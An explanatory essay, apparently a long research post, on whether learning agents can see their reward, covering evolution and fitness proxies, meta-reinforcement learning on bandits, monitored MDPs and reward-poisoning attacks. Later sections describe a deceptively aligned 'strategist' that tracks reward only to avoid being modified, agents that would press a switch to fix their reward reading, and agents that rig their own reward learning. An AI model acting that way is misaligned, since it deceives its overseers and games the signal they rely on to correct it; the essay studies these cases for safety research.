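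Sotala's examples make a gauge look more useful, whichever side is right about the word "target". An inherited liking for dark tree trunks would harm a moth once the trunks became pale. A moth with a fast gauge, and a brain able to learn from it, could find out within its own life which trunks were safe. The argument doesn't rule out selection favoring a tendency to follow the gauge, because this tendency would be a trait like any other.

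The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes more generally that human evolution is evidence about AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that modern humans are a new training run, because a person born today learns from today's world throughout life. This contradicts the common picture of modern humans as the deployed version of a system trained in ancestral times. On Pope's account, prediction errors and reward circuitry together train the brain, and inclusive fitness is part of neither. By his rough count, a brain updates about 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while evolution updates once and does not correct anyone who learns the wrong lesson in that time. Pope therefore thinks the gap between human values and fitness is easy to predict from the two-level arrangement of evolution and lifetime learning, which AI developers do not normally copy.

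If Pope is right, even the fast gauge would have had no effect unless the brain treated a rise in it as rewarding. But some people would have found a rising gauge slightly pleasant, and if they had more surviving children than the others, the liking would have spread. No such variation could exist while fitness was invisible, so selection for this liking is the best reason to think that visibility would have changed human motives.

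How much it would have changed them depends on the gauge's speed. With the slow gauge, people who also liked food would have outcompeted people who liked only the gauge, for the reasons Robson gave. With the fast gauge, a separate liking for food would have helped much less. A fitness-related motive can evolve if fitness is visible during selection, and frequent, prompt feedback makes that motive useful.

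(Some people doubt that there is a bad outcome to explain. There are more than eight billion humans, and a farmer in ancient Sumer who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness about as directly as his concepts allowed. By that standard the hidden signal did little harm, at least until birth rates fell below replacement level in many countries.)

### Simulations with fitness as the reward

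In a simulation, a programmer can drop Pope's two-level arrangement and train agents directly on fitness. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a grid of 50 by 50 squares where agents gather food, attack one another and reproduce. They defined the kinship k(i, j) of two agents as the fraction of gene positions at which they match. While agent i is alive, its reward at each step is

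r(i) = Σ k(i, j), summed over all agents j alive at the next step, including i itself.

At its last step the agent receives a final reward for what happens to its genes afterwards:

final r(i) = K(0) + γ K(1) + γ² K(2) + …

Here K(0) is the total kinship between the dead agent and the agents alive one step after its last, K(1) is the same total a step later, and so on. The factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. The researchers call the whole scheme the evolutionary reward. They remark that it is "given by God" and possible only in a simulation, because the final term depends on what happens after the agent dies. In a worked example with room for 100 agents and γ = 0.9, calculating that term to within 0.1 requires knowing the next 88 steps, while an agent in their experiments lives for at most 50. To avoid simulating that far ahead, they used the estimated future rewards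 of the dead agent's surviving relatives.

The simpler of the two worlds has asexual reproduction and no mutation. It starts with five agents, each with a different one-gene genome, so kinship is either 1 or 0 and the ordinary reward is just the size of the family. The agents learned by a form of Q-learning, which estimates the return from each possible action. Their behavior went through four stages.

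1. They learned to survive, and to attack every agent they met.
2. They gathered enough food to reproduce, and as families grew, relatives killed each other more often than at any other time.
3. They began to spare their kin, and average lifespan reached its peak.
4. Old agents past breeding age let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back. Lifespan fell, but the population grew.

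The final reward explains the fourth stage, since an agent can gain from its own death if its food helps the family. To test whether the cannibalism helped, Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family, and that family ended up smaller. When they ran the same test before the fourth stage, the family ended up larger.

They also compared this method with an evolutionary algorithm that scores whole sets of weights by family size. Trained with the same computing power, the Q-learning agents lived longer and reached larger populations. When the researchers put the best two families from each method in one world, the Q-learners quickly drove the others to extinction. The evolutionary algorithm was not designed for worlds where opponents also learn, so the comparison does not show that Q-learning is better than evolutionary methods in general.

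To speed up training, the researchers sometimes replaced the evolutionary reward with a "sugary" one, which rewards an agent for the food that it and its relatives collect. They describe the evolutionary reward as more correct but slower, because a family that gathers food badly takes a while to starve. With the evolutionary reward, the same four stages appeared, but families took longer to learn and progress was less steady. The researchers found it useful to reward food even though fitness was available as an exact number, which fits the economists' argument about proxies well.

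Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé used a simpler setting in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by h, their genetic similarity:

r*(i) = P(i) + h P(j)

Cooperating changes this reward by hb − c, whatever the other player does. An agent should therefore cooperate when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of relatedness. For example, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, it should cooperate with agents that share more than half its genes.

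The first experiment used 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each, and all of them played one another. They learned to cooperate with sufficiently similar opponents and defect against the rest, and the similarity required for cooperation shifted with the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the agents received only their own payoffs, all of them defected. The second experiment used eight groups of eight genetically identical agents, and no agent could tell its opponents apart. Cooperation was more common when agents mostly met their own group and when the benefit was large relative to the cost. Some cooperation appeared even without the genetic reward, but less.

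These experiments involve no births, deaths or inheritance. The researchers' plans for a larger world include a reward that counts newborns and deaths, as well as two alternatives. One alternative counts every unique related genotype still alive, and the other counts every related agent still alive. The latter is essentially the ordinary reward that Abrantes and colleagues used. These rewards can favor different behavior. If an agent's family stays at ten members for a hundred steps, the agent receives a steady reward for living relatives, but nothing if the reward is births minus deaths. Making fitness visible to an agent therefore requires choosing which of these measures to show.

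### What the simulated agents could observe

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma never observed their fitness. In the first experiment, an agent's only input was its opponent's identity, and in the second it had no information about its opponent. The input never included genes or past rewards. Rewards changed a table of estimated values, which the agent used to choose its next action. An agent that cooperated with opponent 17 had no information that they shared five of six genes. Its situation was similar to that of the siblings Lieberman and colleagues studied, except that the agent learned whom to help within its lifetime, from a reward that already took relatedness into account.

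The agents of Abrantes and colleagues saw much more. Each one observed a 5 by 5 patch of the grid, including the age, health, stored food and kinship of every agent in it, as well as its own position, the total population and the size of its own family. In the asexual world, family size at one step is essentially the reward for the previous step, although the reward was not formally an input. These agents had something like the slow gauge, and they also observed relatedness directly, which no animal can do.

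The researchers tested the effect of the kinship reading by setting it to zero. With the reading intact, the asexual population lost genetic diversity faster in the long run, because members of large families met helpful relatives more often and the largest families grew at the expense of the others. Making one component of fitness visible therefore changed how the agents behaved toward each other, which affected which genes survived.

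They ran no such test on the family-size input, and the self-sacrifice doesn't show that the agents wanted large families. Training had made certain actions more likely in certain situations, and letting a young relative eat the agent's food store may have been one of them. To test whether the agents pursued the number itself, someone would have to make it misleading, for example by showing an agent an inflated family size whenever it stood on a particular square.

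The agents also had no memory. Each saw its current family size but could not compare it with earlier sizes, so it could not learn during its life which of its actions had made the family grow. The researchers planned to remove the family-size input when they added memory. An agent with both memory and that input could have treated a change in family size as feedback on what it had just done.

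## How memory-based meta-learners take in reward and use it

Unlike the simulated agents of Abrantes and colleagues, a memory-based meta-learner can remember earlier events in its current task, including its rewards. The memory is usually the hidden state of a recurrent neural network, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and its new input. A reward from fifty steps ago can therefore still influence the next action.

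### One trial, step by step

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method in the same year. In RL², training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a fixed distribution, for example one maze out of many possible mazes.
2. Reset the network's hidden state.
3. At each time step, give the network its current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. (Placeholders fill the gaps at the very first step.)
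4. Let the network choose an action. The environment carries it out and computes the next reward.
5. When an episode ends, return the environment to a starting position but keep the hidden state. The task stays the same.
6. After n episodes the trial is over, and the next one starts from step 1 with a new task.
7. After a batch of trials, update the weights to raise the expected total reward per trial.

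The quantity that step 7 tries to raise is

J(θ) = E[ R(1) + γ R(2) + γ² R(3) + … + γ^(H−1) R(H) ]

where H is the number of time steps in all n episodes together, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over tasks as well as over chance events within them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would stop the sum at the end of each episode. Here it continues, so an agent can gain from a poor first episode if it learns something useful for the second. In one experiment by Duan and colleagues, the agent earned 1 for reaching a target in a maze and lost 0.04 at every time step. The maze and the target's position stayed fixed throughout a trial. The best strategy is therefore to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards.

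The same number R(t) appears in step 3 as the observed reward and in step 7 as the counted reward. The weights don't change during a trial, so anything the network learns about this maze has to be in its hidden state. The network still adapts to new tasks when designers stop the weight updates after training, as Wang and colleagues did in all their tests.

Their version instead treats each task as one continuous run, which they call an episode and which corresponds to a trial here. In the bandit tasks, the network also receives the current step number. They use a different type of recurrent network and a different learning rule for the weights, so the method does not seem to depend on either choice.

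### What the early networks learned

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits whose options, or arms, each pay 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. They drew each arm's probability uniformly between 0 and 1. With five arms and ten pulls, the trained network earned 6.7 on average over 1,000 new bandits, while random choice earned 5.0. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would have earned about 8.3. The table compares the network with three human-designed bandit algorithms.

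| Setting | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² fell behind in the hardest setting. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index method when it was trained to imitate that method's choices. So the network could represent a better strategy, but the outer loop had not found it.

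These networks were small and their scores are now of historical interest, but the results show that an outer loop can produce a working inner loop that nobody designed. Wang and colleagues found that this inner loop can use reward in ways a standard bandit algorithm does not. One of their bandits had eleven arms and lasted five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, a target arm gave 5, and the eleventh gave a small reward that revealed the target's position. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant the target was arm 2.

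The eleventh arm gives an average reward of only 0.55, while any other arm gives an average of 1.4 on the first pull. But an agent that starts with the eleventh arm can then collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until the target turns up gives an expected total of 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the target. It gave up some expected reward on the first pull because the size of the eleventh arm's reward showed which arm was the target.

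### Why the network needs to see its reward

A simpler bandit with two arms makes it possible to calculate how much the reward input is worth. At the start of each trial, a coin toss decides which arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and which does so with probability 0.2. Each trial lasts ten pulls, and the arms look the same in every trial.

A blind agent receives no reward input, so its choices cannot depend on which arm is better. Whatever rule it follows, it picks the better arm half of the time on average. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 per pull, or 5.0 over ten pulls. More training would not help, because the weight updates, although they use the reward, favor the left arm as often as the right across many trials.

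An agent that sees its reward can do better from the second pull on. Suppose it pulls the left arm and gets 1. Before the pull, its belief that the left arm was better was 0.5. By Bayes' rule, its belief is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Another pull of the left arm then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first pull had given no reward, the right arm would have had this expected reward instead. Both arms are equally informative, so the agent never has to give up reward to learn and should always pull the arm that currently looks better.

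| Pull | Chance of picking the better arm | Expected reward per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The total is about 7.21, compared with 8.0 for an agent that knew the better arm in advance. (The third pull is worth no more than the second because two results either agree, which leaves the choice unchanged, or cancel out and leave the agent guessing.)

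The blind agent has a problem because the tasks differ only in which choice is rewarded. If the better arm were always green, a network could find it without a reward input. Wang and colleagues built a visual task without such a cue, based on an old experiment with monkeys. The network was shown the same two unfamiliar pictures repeatedly, on randomly changing sides. Choosing one picture gave a reward of 1, and choosing the other gave −1. Nothing in the pictures showed which was which, so the first choice was a guess. After one result, the successful networks chose the right picture every time, even if their first choice had been wrong.

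### Memory as a belief about the task

The ideal agent in the example doesn't need to remember every pull. It only needs a count d, which goes up by one when a result favors the left arm (left paid, or right did not) and down by one when a result favors the right. Its belief that the left arm is better is then

b = 4^d / (4^d + 1)

which gives 0.5 for d = 0, 0.8 for d = 1 and 0.94 for d = 2.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that trained recurrent networks do something similar in general. They describe the whole collection of tasks as a single environment in which one fact, the identity of the current task, is hidden. An agent that acts well in such an environment needs a belief state, a probability for each possible value of what it cannot see. Where only the task is hidden and only rewards carry information about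 it, their update rule reduces to

new b(task) = η × P(reward | task, action) × old b(task)

The constant η makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward serves as evidence through the probability of receiving it in each task. The full rule also uses observations and movements between states as evidence.

They tested the idea by comparing RL² with a control they called RL¹. RL¹ lost its memory after every episode, but from the second episode on its input included the identity of the task. If RL² carries only a belief about the task from one episode to the next, the two agents should behave alike.

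One test used a bandit with two arms, one of which always gave a reward of 1 while the other gave none. Both agents guessed on the first pull and chose correctly from then on, for an average total reward of 9.5 over ten pulls. The other test was a corridor with a goal at the left or right end. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second. The two agents also learned at similar speeds in training.

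This is good evidence that knowing the task is enough to produce RL²'s behavior in these environments. It is weaker evidence about how the network stores that knowledge, because Alver and Precup compared behavior and did not decode the belief from the hidden state. Their tasks were also so simple that the first informative result identified the task, so an agent never had to act on a belief of 0.8. In the example bandit, a network could earn 7.21 by storing the count d rather than a probability.

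The account does explain some failures. Earlier experiments had found that RL² performs poorly when rewards are sparse. Alver and Precup reply that without a reward, the agent has nothing to update its belief from. However, a reward of zero can still be informative if another task would have given a reward at that point. For example, if the agent reaches the left end of the corridor and gets nothing, it can infer that the goal is on the right. In another case, a simulated ant robot trained only on walking forward could not learn to walk backward. Alver and Precup say this is because walking backward was not among its training tasks.

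Training can also build in assumptions that are wrong for a new task. In the example bandit, a failure on the left arm is a reason to try the right. This is a mistake if the arms are independent, since both may be bad. Wang and colleagues found that, when tested on independent arms, networks trained on linked arms did worse than networks trained on independent ones.

### When the better arm changes

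Suppose a network without a reward input trains on a single task in which the left arm always gives a reward with probability 0.8. It learns to pull left and earns 8.0 on average in ten pulls. If its designers then freeze the weights and someone later swaps the arms, the network keeps pulling left and earns 2.0 on average, less than random choice would. Its input is the same as before the swap, so its behavior can't change until someone resumes the weight updates.

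A recurrent network with a reward input can switch to the right arm, but only if that input was useful during training. If the network had trained on the same single task, always pulling left would have been the best policy, and it could have learned that policy without using the reward input.

Training also affects how quickly the network switches. If an ideal learner assumes that the arms never change within a trial, then after eight successes and two failures on the left arm, d is 6 and the odds that left is better are 4,096 to 1. If the arms then swap, each further pull of the left arm lowers d by 0.6 on average, so the learner needs about ten pulls to return to even odds. For a learner that expects a swap with probability 0.1 before every pull, the belief that left is better stays below about 0.87 even after a long run of successes. Two failures in a row then bring it down to 0.32, and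 the learner switches.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits whose reward probabilities changed rarely in some runs and often in others. The network could infer which kind of run it was in only from its own rewards. With its weights frozen, it lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling, UCB or a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. When they fitted the learning rule to the network's choices, the fitted learning rate was higher in the runs with frequent changes. So the network had learned to give old rewards less weight when they were likely to be out of date.

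### Evolved networks and larger systems

The outer loop does not have to calculate gradients. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained some networks with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the weights and favor those that score well. Each network ran several episodes in the same random maze and kept its memory each time it reached the goal. Its score depended on the length of its path in the last episode.

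Unlike RL², these networks had no reward input. They saw only the 3 by 3 block of squares around them and, like animals, had to adapt from what they observed. They could do this because the mazes differed in layout, which an agent can explore, and because an agent that reached the goal could see that it was suddenly back at the start.

An evolutionary outer loop could also train a network that has a reward input. In the example bandit, selection on total reward would favor variants that use the input, because a variant that uses it well can have an expected total of up to 7.21, compared with at most 5.0 for one that ignores it. This would correspond to the previous section's case of natural selection with a fast gauge, at least for tasks in which reward arrives promptly.

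DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is a much larger memory-based learner. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, place it at the end of a line that began with RL². They discuss two techniques that helped scale it up: distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another, and an automated curriculum, which selects tasks as the agent trains. They also note that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that researchers used to produce with this kind of special training, and that it is hard to tell how far this counts as meta-learning.

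A language model can use its prompt as memory. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at the same task, stopping at the first success. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and the next prompt contained both the failed attempt and the reflection.

Success earned a reward of 10 and failure 0. For an action at step t of attempt n, the training procedure counted

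G(n, t) = g(n, t) + 0.6 g(n+1) + 0.6² g(n+2) + …

where g(n, t) is the return from the rest of the current attempt and g(n+1), g(n+2) and so on are the returns of later attempts. If the model fails twice and then succeeds, its actions in the first attempt still receive a credit of up to 3.6. The researchers compared this with the best ordinary method they tried, which trained on the same number of attempts but treated each one separately. The table gives success rates in percent.

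| Task | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, across attempts | Within three, ordinary | Within three, across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts did worse at first and better by the end, as one would expect if it uses the first attempt partly to gather information. Training it took about twice as long, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

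In these experiments, the model observed its reward as a sentence. The example prompts of Jiang and colleagues contain a statement that the task was not successfully completed, but no reward number. The model could still learn a great deal without a number. In Minesweeper, for example, the record of the first attempt shows which mine ended it, and that mine is in the same place on the second attempt. The model did even better at Minesweeper (80.5%) when its memory held only its own reflections.

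### Rewards that count but cannot be seen

The methods so far either show the network every reward or show it none. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, covers the cases in between. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, divide the world into an environment, which produces a reward rE at every step, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees it. The agent receives either the true value of rE or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reading". The monitor may also have a reward of its own, rM, such as a charge for switching it on. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of

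Σ γ^(t−1) [ rE(t) + rM(t) ]

This sum includes every environment reward, seen or unseen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees its rewards, but its task is the same. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn on a monitor that shows its rewards, but it is penalized for doing so. Once it knows where the reward is, its best policy is to go there with the monitor off, even though it will not see the reward it earns.

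The framework assumes a truthful monitor, which may hide a reward but never reports a false one. This assumption excludes faults and tampering that can make the observed reward differ from the counted one.

In a Mon-MDP, ⊥ hides the reward from the whole learner, including its learning rule. This is a stronger sense of "hidden" than in the example bandit, where the blind agent received no reward input but its weight updates still used the reward. Fitness is hidden from an organism in the stronger sense.

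Seeing the reward only occasionally can be enough. Suppose the agent in the example bandit sees its reward only on the first pull, while all ten rewards still count in training. The first pull is worth 0.5 and each of the other nine is worth 0.68, for a total of 6.62. Seeing one reward therefore gives the agent almost three quarters of the gain it would get from seeing all ten.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied a simulated robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward, losing 0.2 per step when it did. One version had a reward model, a network that learns from the visible rewards to predict the hidden ones. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. Another version, which treated every hidden reward as zero, kept asking, presumably because it counted watering a plant as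 worthless unless it saw the reward.

In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water plants properly in both halves, because the reward model generalized from the left half to the right. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus reduced the reward by 1. The robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The human taste for sweetness can go wrong in a similar way.

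Caution reduces such errors. In another experiment, the researchers trained 500 reward models and chose policies that scored well even under the most pessimistic models in random samples of ten. The robot then watered some unfamiliar plants only about a fifth as often as before, and ordinary plants at least as much. Kazemipour and colleagues go further and have the agent assume the worst about any reward it still hasn't seen after enough attempts. If one path leads to gold and another leads to something the agent can never observe, which could be a snake or a larger treasure, the agent takes the gold.

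This advice doesn't help when every reward is hidden, because all actions then have the same worst case and any policy might be the best one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call such a problem hopeless. An ancestral human who tried to learn from inclusive fitness alone would have faced a hopeless problem, but natural selection had already supplied proxies. A Mon-MDP has no outer loop like natural selection, so an agent in a hopeless one can do well only if its designers supply something similar to those proxies.

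## Whether the reward input serves as evidence or as the goal

On the example bandit, whose two arms give reward with probability 0.8 and 0.2, an agent can average more than 5.0 only by using its observed reward. It may use that reward as evidence or treat it as the goal. A driver watches the fuel gauge because she cares about the fuel, so she would gain nothing by gluing the needle to "full", while an arcade player may care only about the score on the screen. As long as the gauge and the score are accurate, the driver and the player behave in much the same way.

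### Three agents with the same training record

Imagine three agents that have each learned to play the example bandit as well as possible.

- The evidence reader has an internal goal, which is to pull the arm that really pays. It treats the observed reward as evidence about which arm that is.
- The reading maximizer wants the observed reward itself to be high.
- The strategist wants something unrelated that it can only get after training. It tracks reward because a poor score would lead the outer loop to change its weights, and its goal along with them.

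Suppose the left arm gives a 1 on the first pull. The evidence reader thinks left is probably the better arm, the reading maximizer expects higher readings from it, and the strategist expects it to score best, so all three pull left again. They also make the same choice after every other sequence of results, because the observed and counted rewards are always equal in training, so all three average 7.21 over ten pulls. The weight update depends on the score, so it does not favor any of them, though training may reach one more easily from the starting weights.

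If a fault froze the reading at 1, an agent that uses the reading as evidence would, if it noticed the fault, prefer a working display, even one that showed lower numbers. An agent that maximizes the reading would have no reason to want a repair, because the reading would already be as high as possible.

In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the evidence reader has internalized the objective. In what they call corrigible alignment, the agent models the objective from its input, and the weight updates make its goal point to whatever that model contains. The reading maximizer is a crude version of this, since its goal points to a number in the input. The strategist is deceptively aligned, because it models the objective and serves it only as a means to another goal.

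The match is only approximate for the reading maximizer, because a goal can refer either to the number on the display or to whatever the designers are actually counting. An agent with the second kind of goal would treat a broken display as a bad source of information, so it would behave like an evidence reader.

Deceptive alignment also requires more than the other two cases. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the agent must have an objective that extends across weight updates, model that it is being selected for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. Ordinary training on the example bandit encourages none of this. The agent loses its memory after ten pulls, and nothing it does in one trial affects its reward in the next.

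Their arguments support different answers about which case is most likely. Finding out an objective takes time, so pressure to compute quickly favors internalization. Pressure toward short descriptions favors the other two cases, because the input supplies part of the objective and the weights don't have to store it. Memory that lasts across episodes could also let an agent work out the objective faster than the weight updates can change its goal.

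A real network may fit none of these descriptions. It could play the example bandit perfectly by keeping a running count and pulling the arm in the lead, without having any goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, avoid this problem by defining goals through behavior. They count an agent's behavior as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally.

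### When designers build in the evidence view

The agent proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is designed to treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward function with certain training situations in mind. The function works in those situations but may reward harmful behavior in one the designer never thought of, such as a new type of terrain. The agent therefore infers which true objectives would have made the function a sensible choice for the training environment, and it plans cautiously where those objectives disagree.

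Their evidence is the reward function as a whole, while a meta-learner gets individual rewards. They also specified how the agent should interpret its evidence, whereas a meta-learner's interpretation is whatever the weight updates happened to produce.

An agent that really treats reward as evidence of its goal can still cause trouble if its actions affect the evidence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. These agents may deliberately steer their learning toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. For example, a robot that is unsure whether its owner wants the garage cleaned or just locked might ask in a way that invites the answer "locked".

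Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot push it toward an easier reward function, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. A bandit agent that treats reward as evidence is safe in this respect, because which arm is better was settled before the first pull and no action can change it.

### The reward side-channel experiment

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes a test of how a trained agent uses its reward input. Researchers would train an agent by reinforcement learning with the previous step's reward as part of its observation. The network would need some form of memory to track its return over several steps. At test time, they would alter the observed reward and measure how far the agent keeps optimizing the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one.

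He wanted two comparisons, one with an agent that never receives its reward and one with an agent that sees the next step's reward for each available action before it chooses. As extensions, he suggested adding noise to the observed reward or replacing it with a function of the reward, such as the output of a randomly initialized neural network.

In the comments, Hubinger predicted that an agent that has purely internalized its objective should either keep succeeding by the original reward but not by the altered one, or do poorly by both. An agent that relies purely on a model of the objective should fail by the original reward and succeed by the altered one. He considered this last outcome the interesting one and wanted to know under what circumstances it would appear.

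No published run of this experiment seems to exist, although Hubinger invited anyone interested to take it up.

### Flipping the reading on the example bandit

The example bandit is simple enough that we can work out what the experiment would show. Suppose an agent has learned to play it perfectly, and we then freeze its weights and flip its reward input so that a reward of 1 appears as 0 and a reward of 0 appears as 1.

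The first pull is a guess, so the counted and observed rewards both average 0.5. If the agent picks the better arm first, that arm pays with probability 0.8, in which case the agent sees a 0 and switches to the worse arm. If it picks the worse arm first, it gets no payment with probability 0.8, in which case it sees a 1 and stays. Either way, it pulls the better arm on the second pull with probability only 0.2.

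| | Counted reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pull 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Total | 0.82 | 1.18 |

Over all ten pulls, the agent earns 2.79 in counted reward while observing 7.21. The next table adds Hubinger's comparison agents, assuming the two arms' rewards are independent.

| What the agent sees | Counted, normal reading | Counted, flipped reading | Observed, flipped reading |
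|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 5.0 | 5.0 | none |
| The last reward | 7.21 | 2.79 | 7.21 |
| The next reward for each arm | 8.4 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

(The agent that sees the next rewards picks an arm that is about to pay whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84 on each pull.)

Three different agents produce the result in the middle row, which is the interesting case by Hubinger's predictions because the agent fails by the original reward and succeeds by the altered one. The evidence reader aims to pull the arm that gives the real reward, but the false readings lead it to the wrong arm. The reading maximizer gets the same numbers because its goal is a high reading. So does a strategist that relies on the reading to know what the outer loop counts.

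More trials or a better measurement would not distinguish the three agents, because a flipped trial in which left is better looks to them exactly like an ordinary trial in which right is better. They all met thousands of those ordinary trials in training and learned to play them the same way. More generally, agents that are all optimal in training will choose the same action after any sequence of inputs that training could have produced, except where two actions are equally good. To tell them apart, a test has to create a situation that never came up in training and in which different actions would best serve their goals.

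Adding random noise to the reading, one of Hubinger's extensions, does not create such a situation here. For example, if each reading flips with probability 0.1, the arm that gives reward more often still has the higher average reading.

### An agent that false readings mislead

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) ran an experiment similar to the flipped bandit. They wanted to protect agents from an attacker who falsifies their rewards. As far as they knew, nobody had studied such attacks on meta-learners before.

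Their agent was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and its memory was a record of its past actions and rewards. Each bandit had five arms, with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and lasted 500 pulls. The researchers trained an attacker to make the agent's true reward as low as possible. The attacker could falsify the observed reward on 40% of the pulls, mostly within a budget that limited the size of the changes. They measured regret, the true reward the agent lost compared with always pulling the best arm. An agent that chose at random would have a regret of about 167.

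| Agent | Regret, accurate readings | Regret, falsified readings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Transformer trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 |

The false readings made the standard transformer's regret about five times as high. But the researchers had trained this network by supervised learning to predict the best action, which they supplied, from a record of play. Since it wasn't trained to maximize reward, it is hard to see how it could have come to want high readings for their own sake. The attack raised regret even more for Thompson sampling, a formula designed by people that doesn't want anything. An agent can therefore chase false rewards without having reward as its goal.

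The transformer trained against attackers had learned to correct for false readings, as an agent that treats reward as evidence should if it knows the readings are unreliable. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it does something like Bayesian inference, allowing for the corruption. This can only work if the readings still contain some information about which arm is better. If training on the example bandit flipped the reading in a random half of the trials, even a perfect agent would learn nothing from the readings and average 5.0. The protection was also fairly specific to the kind of attacker used in training. An attacker that could adapt to the agent's past behavior raised the regret of a transformer trained only against simpler attackers to 88.1.

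### Tests that could separate evidence from goal

One way to improve the flipped bandit is to give the agent evidence of success that does not depend on the reading. Suppose every payment also drops a marble into a tray that the agent can see. In some training trials the tray is covered, and in others the reading is blank, so the network has to learn to use both. At test time, the agent sees both the tray and the reading, but the reading is flipped.

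An agent whose goal is marbles, and which uses the reading only as a clue to where they are, now ignores the reading and collects 7.21 marbles. A reading maximizer collects 2.79. An evidence reader whose goal is the counted reward, and which gives marbles and readings equal weight, averages 5.0 because the two kinds of evidence cancel out on every pull. If it gives the reading more weight than the marbles, it collects 2.79, the same as the reading maximizer, which makes the result harder to interpret.

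An action that changes only the reading would settle that case. Suppose the agent can give up its first pull to press a switch that sets the reading to 1 for the rest of the trial. If the tray is covered, an evidence reader would lose by pressing it, because the reading would no longer help it tell the arms apart and its average total would fall from 7.21 to 4.5. A reading maximizer would gain, because it would observe nine 1s instead of an expected total of 7.21. This holds however much the agent trusts the reading, since the switch makes the reading useless as evidence.

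The agent has to know what the switch does before it can make this choice, which is difficult to arrange. If the switch were present throughout training, the weight updates would train every agent to leave it alone, because pressing it reduces the counted reward. If the switch appears only at test time, a small network cannot know what it does. The test therefore suits agents that can understand an explanation or work out the effect of something new.

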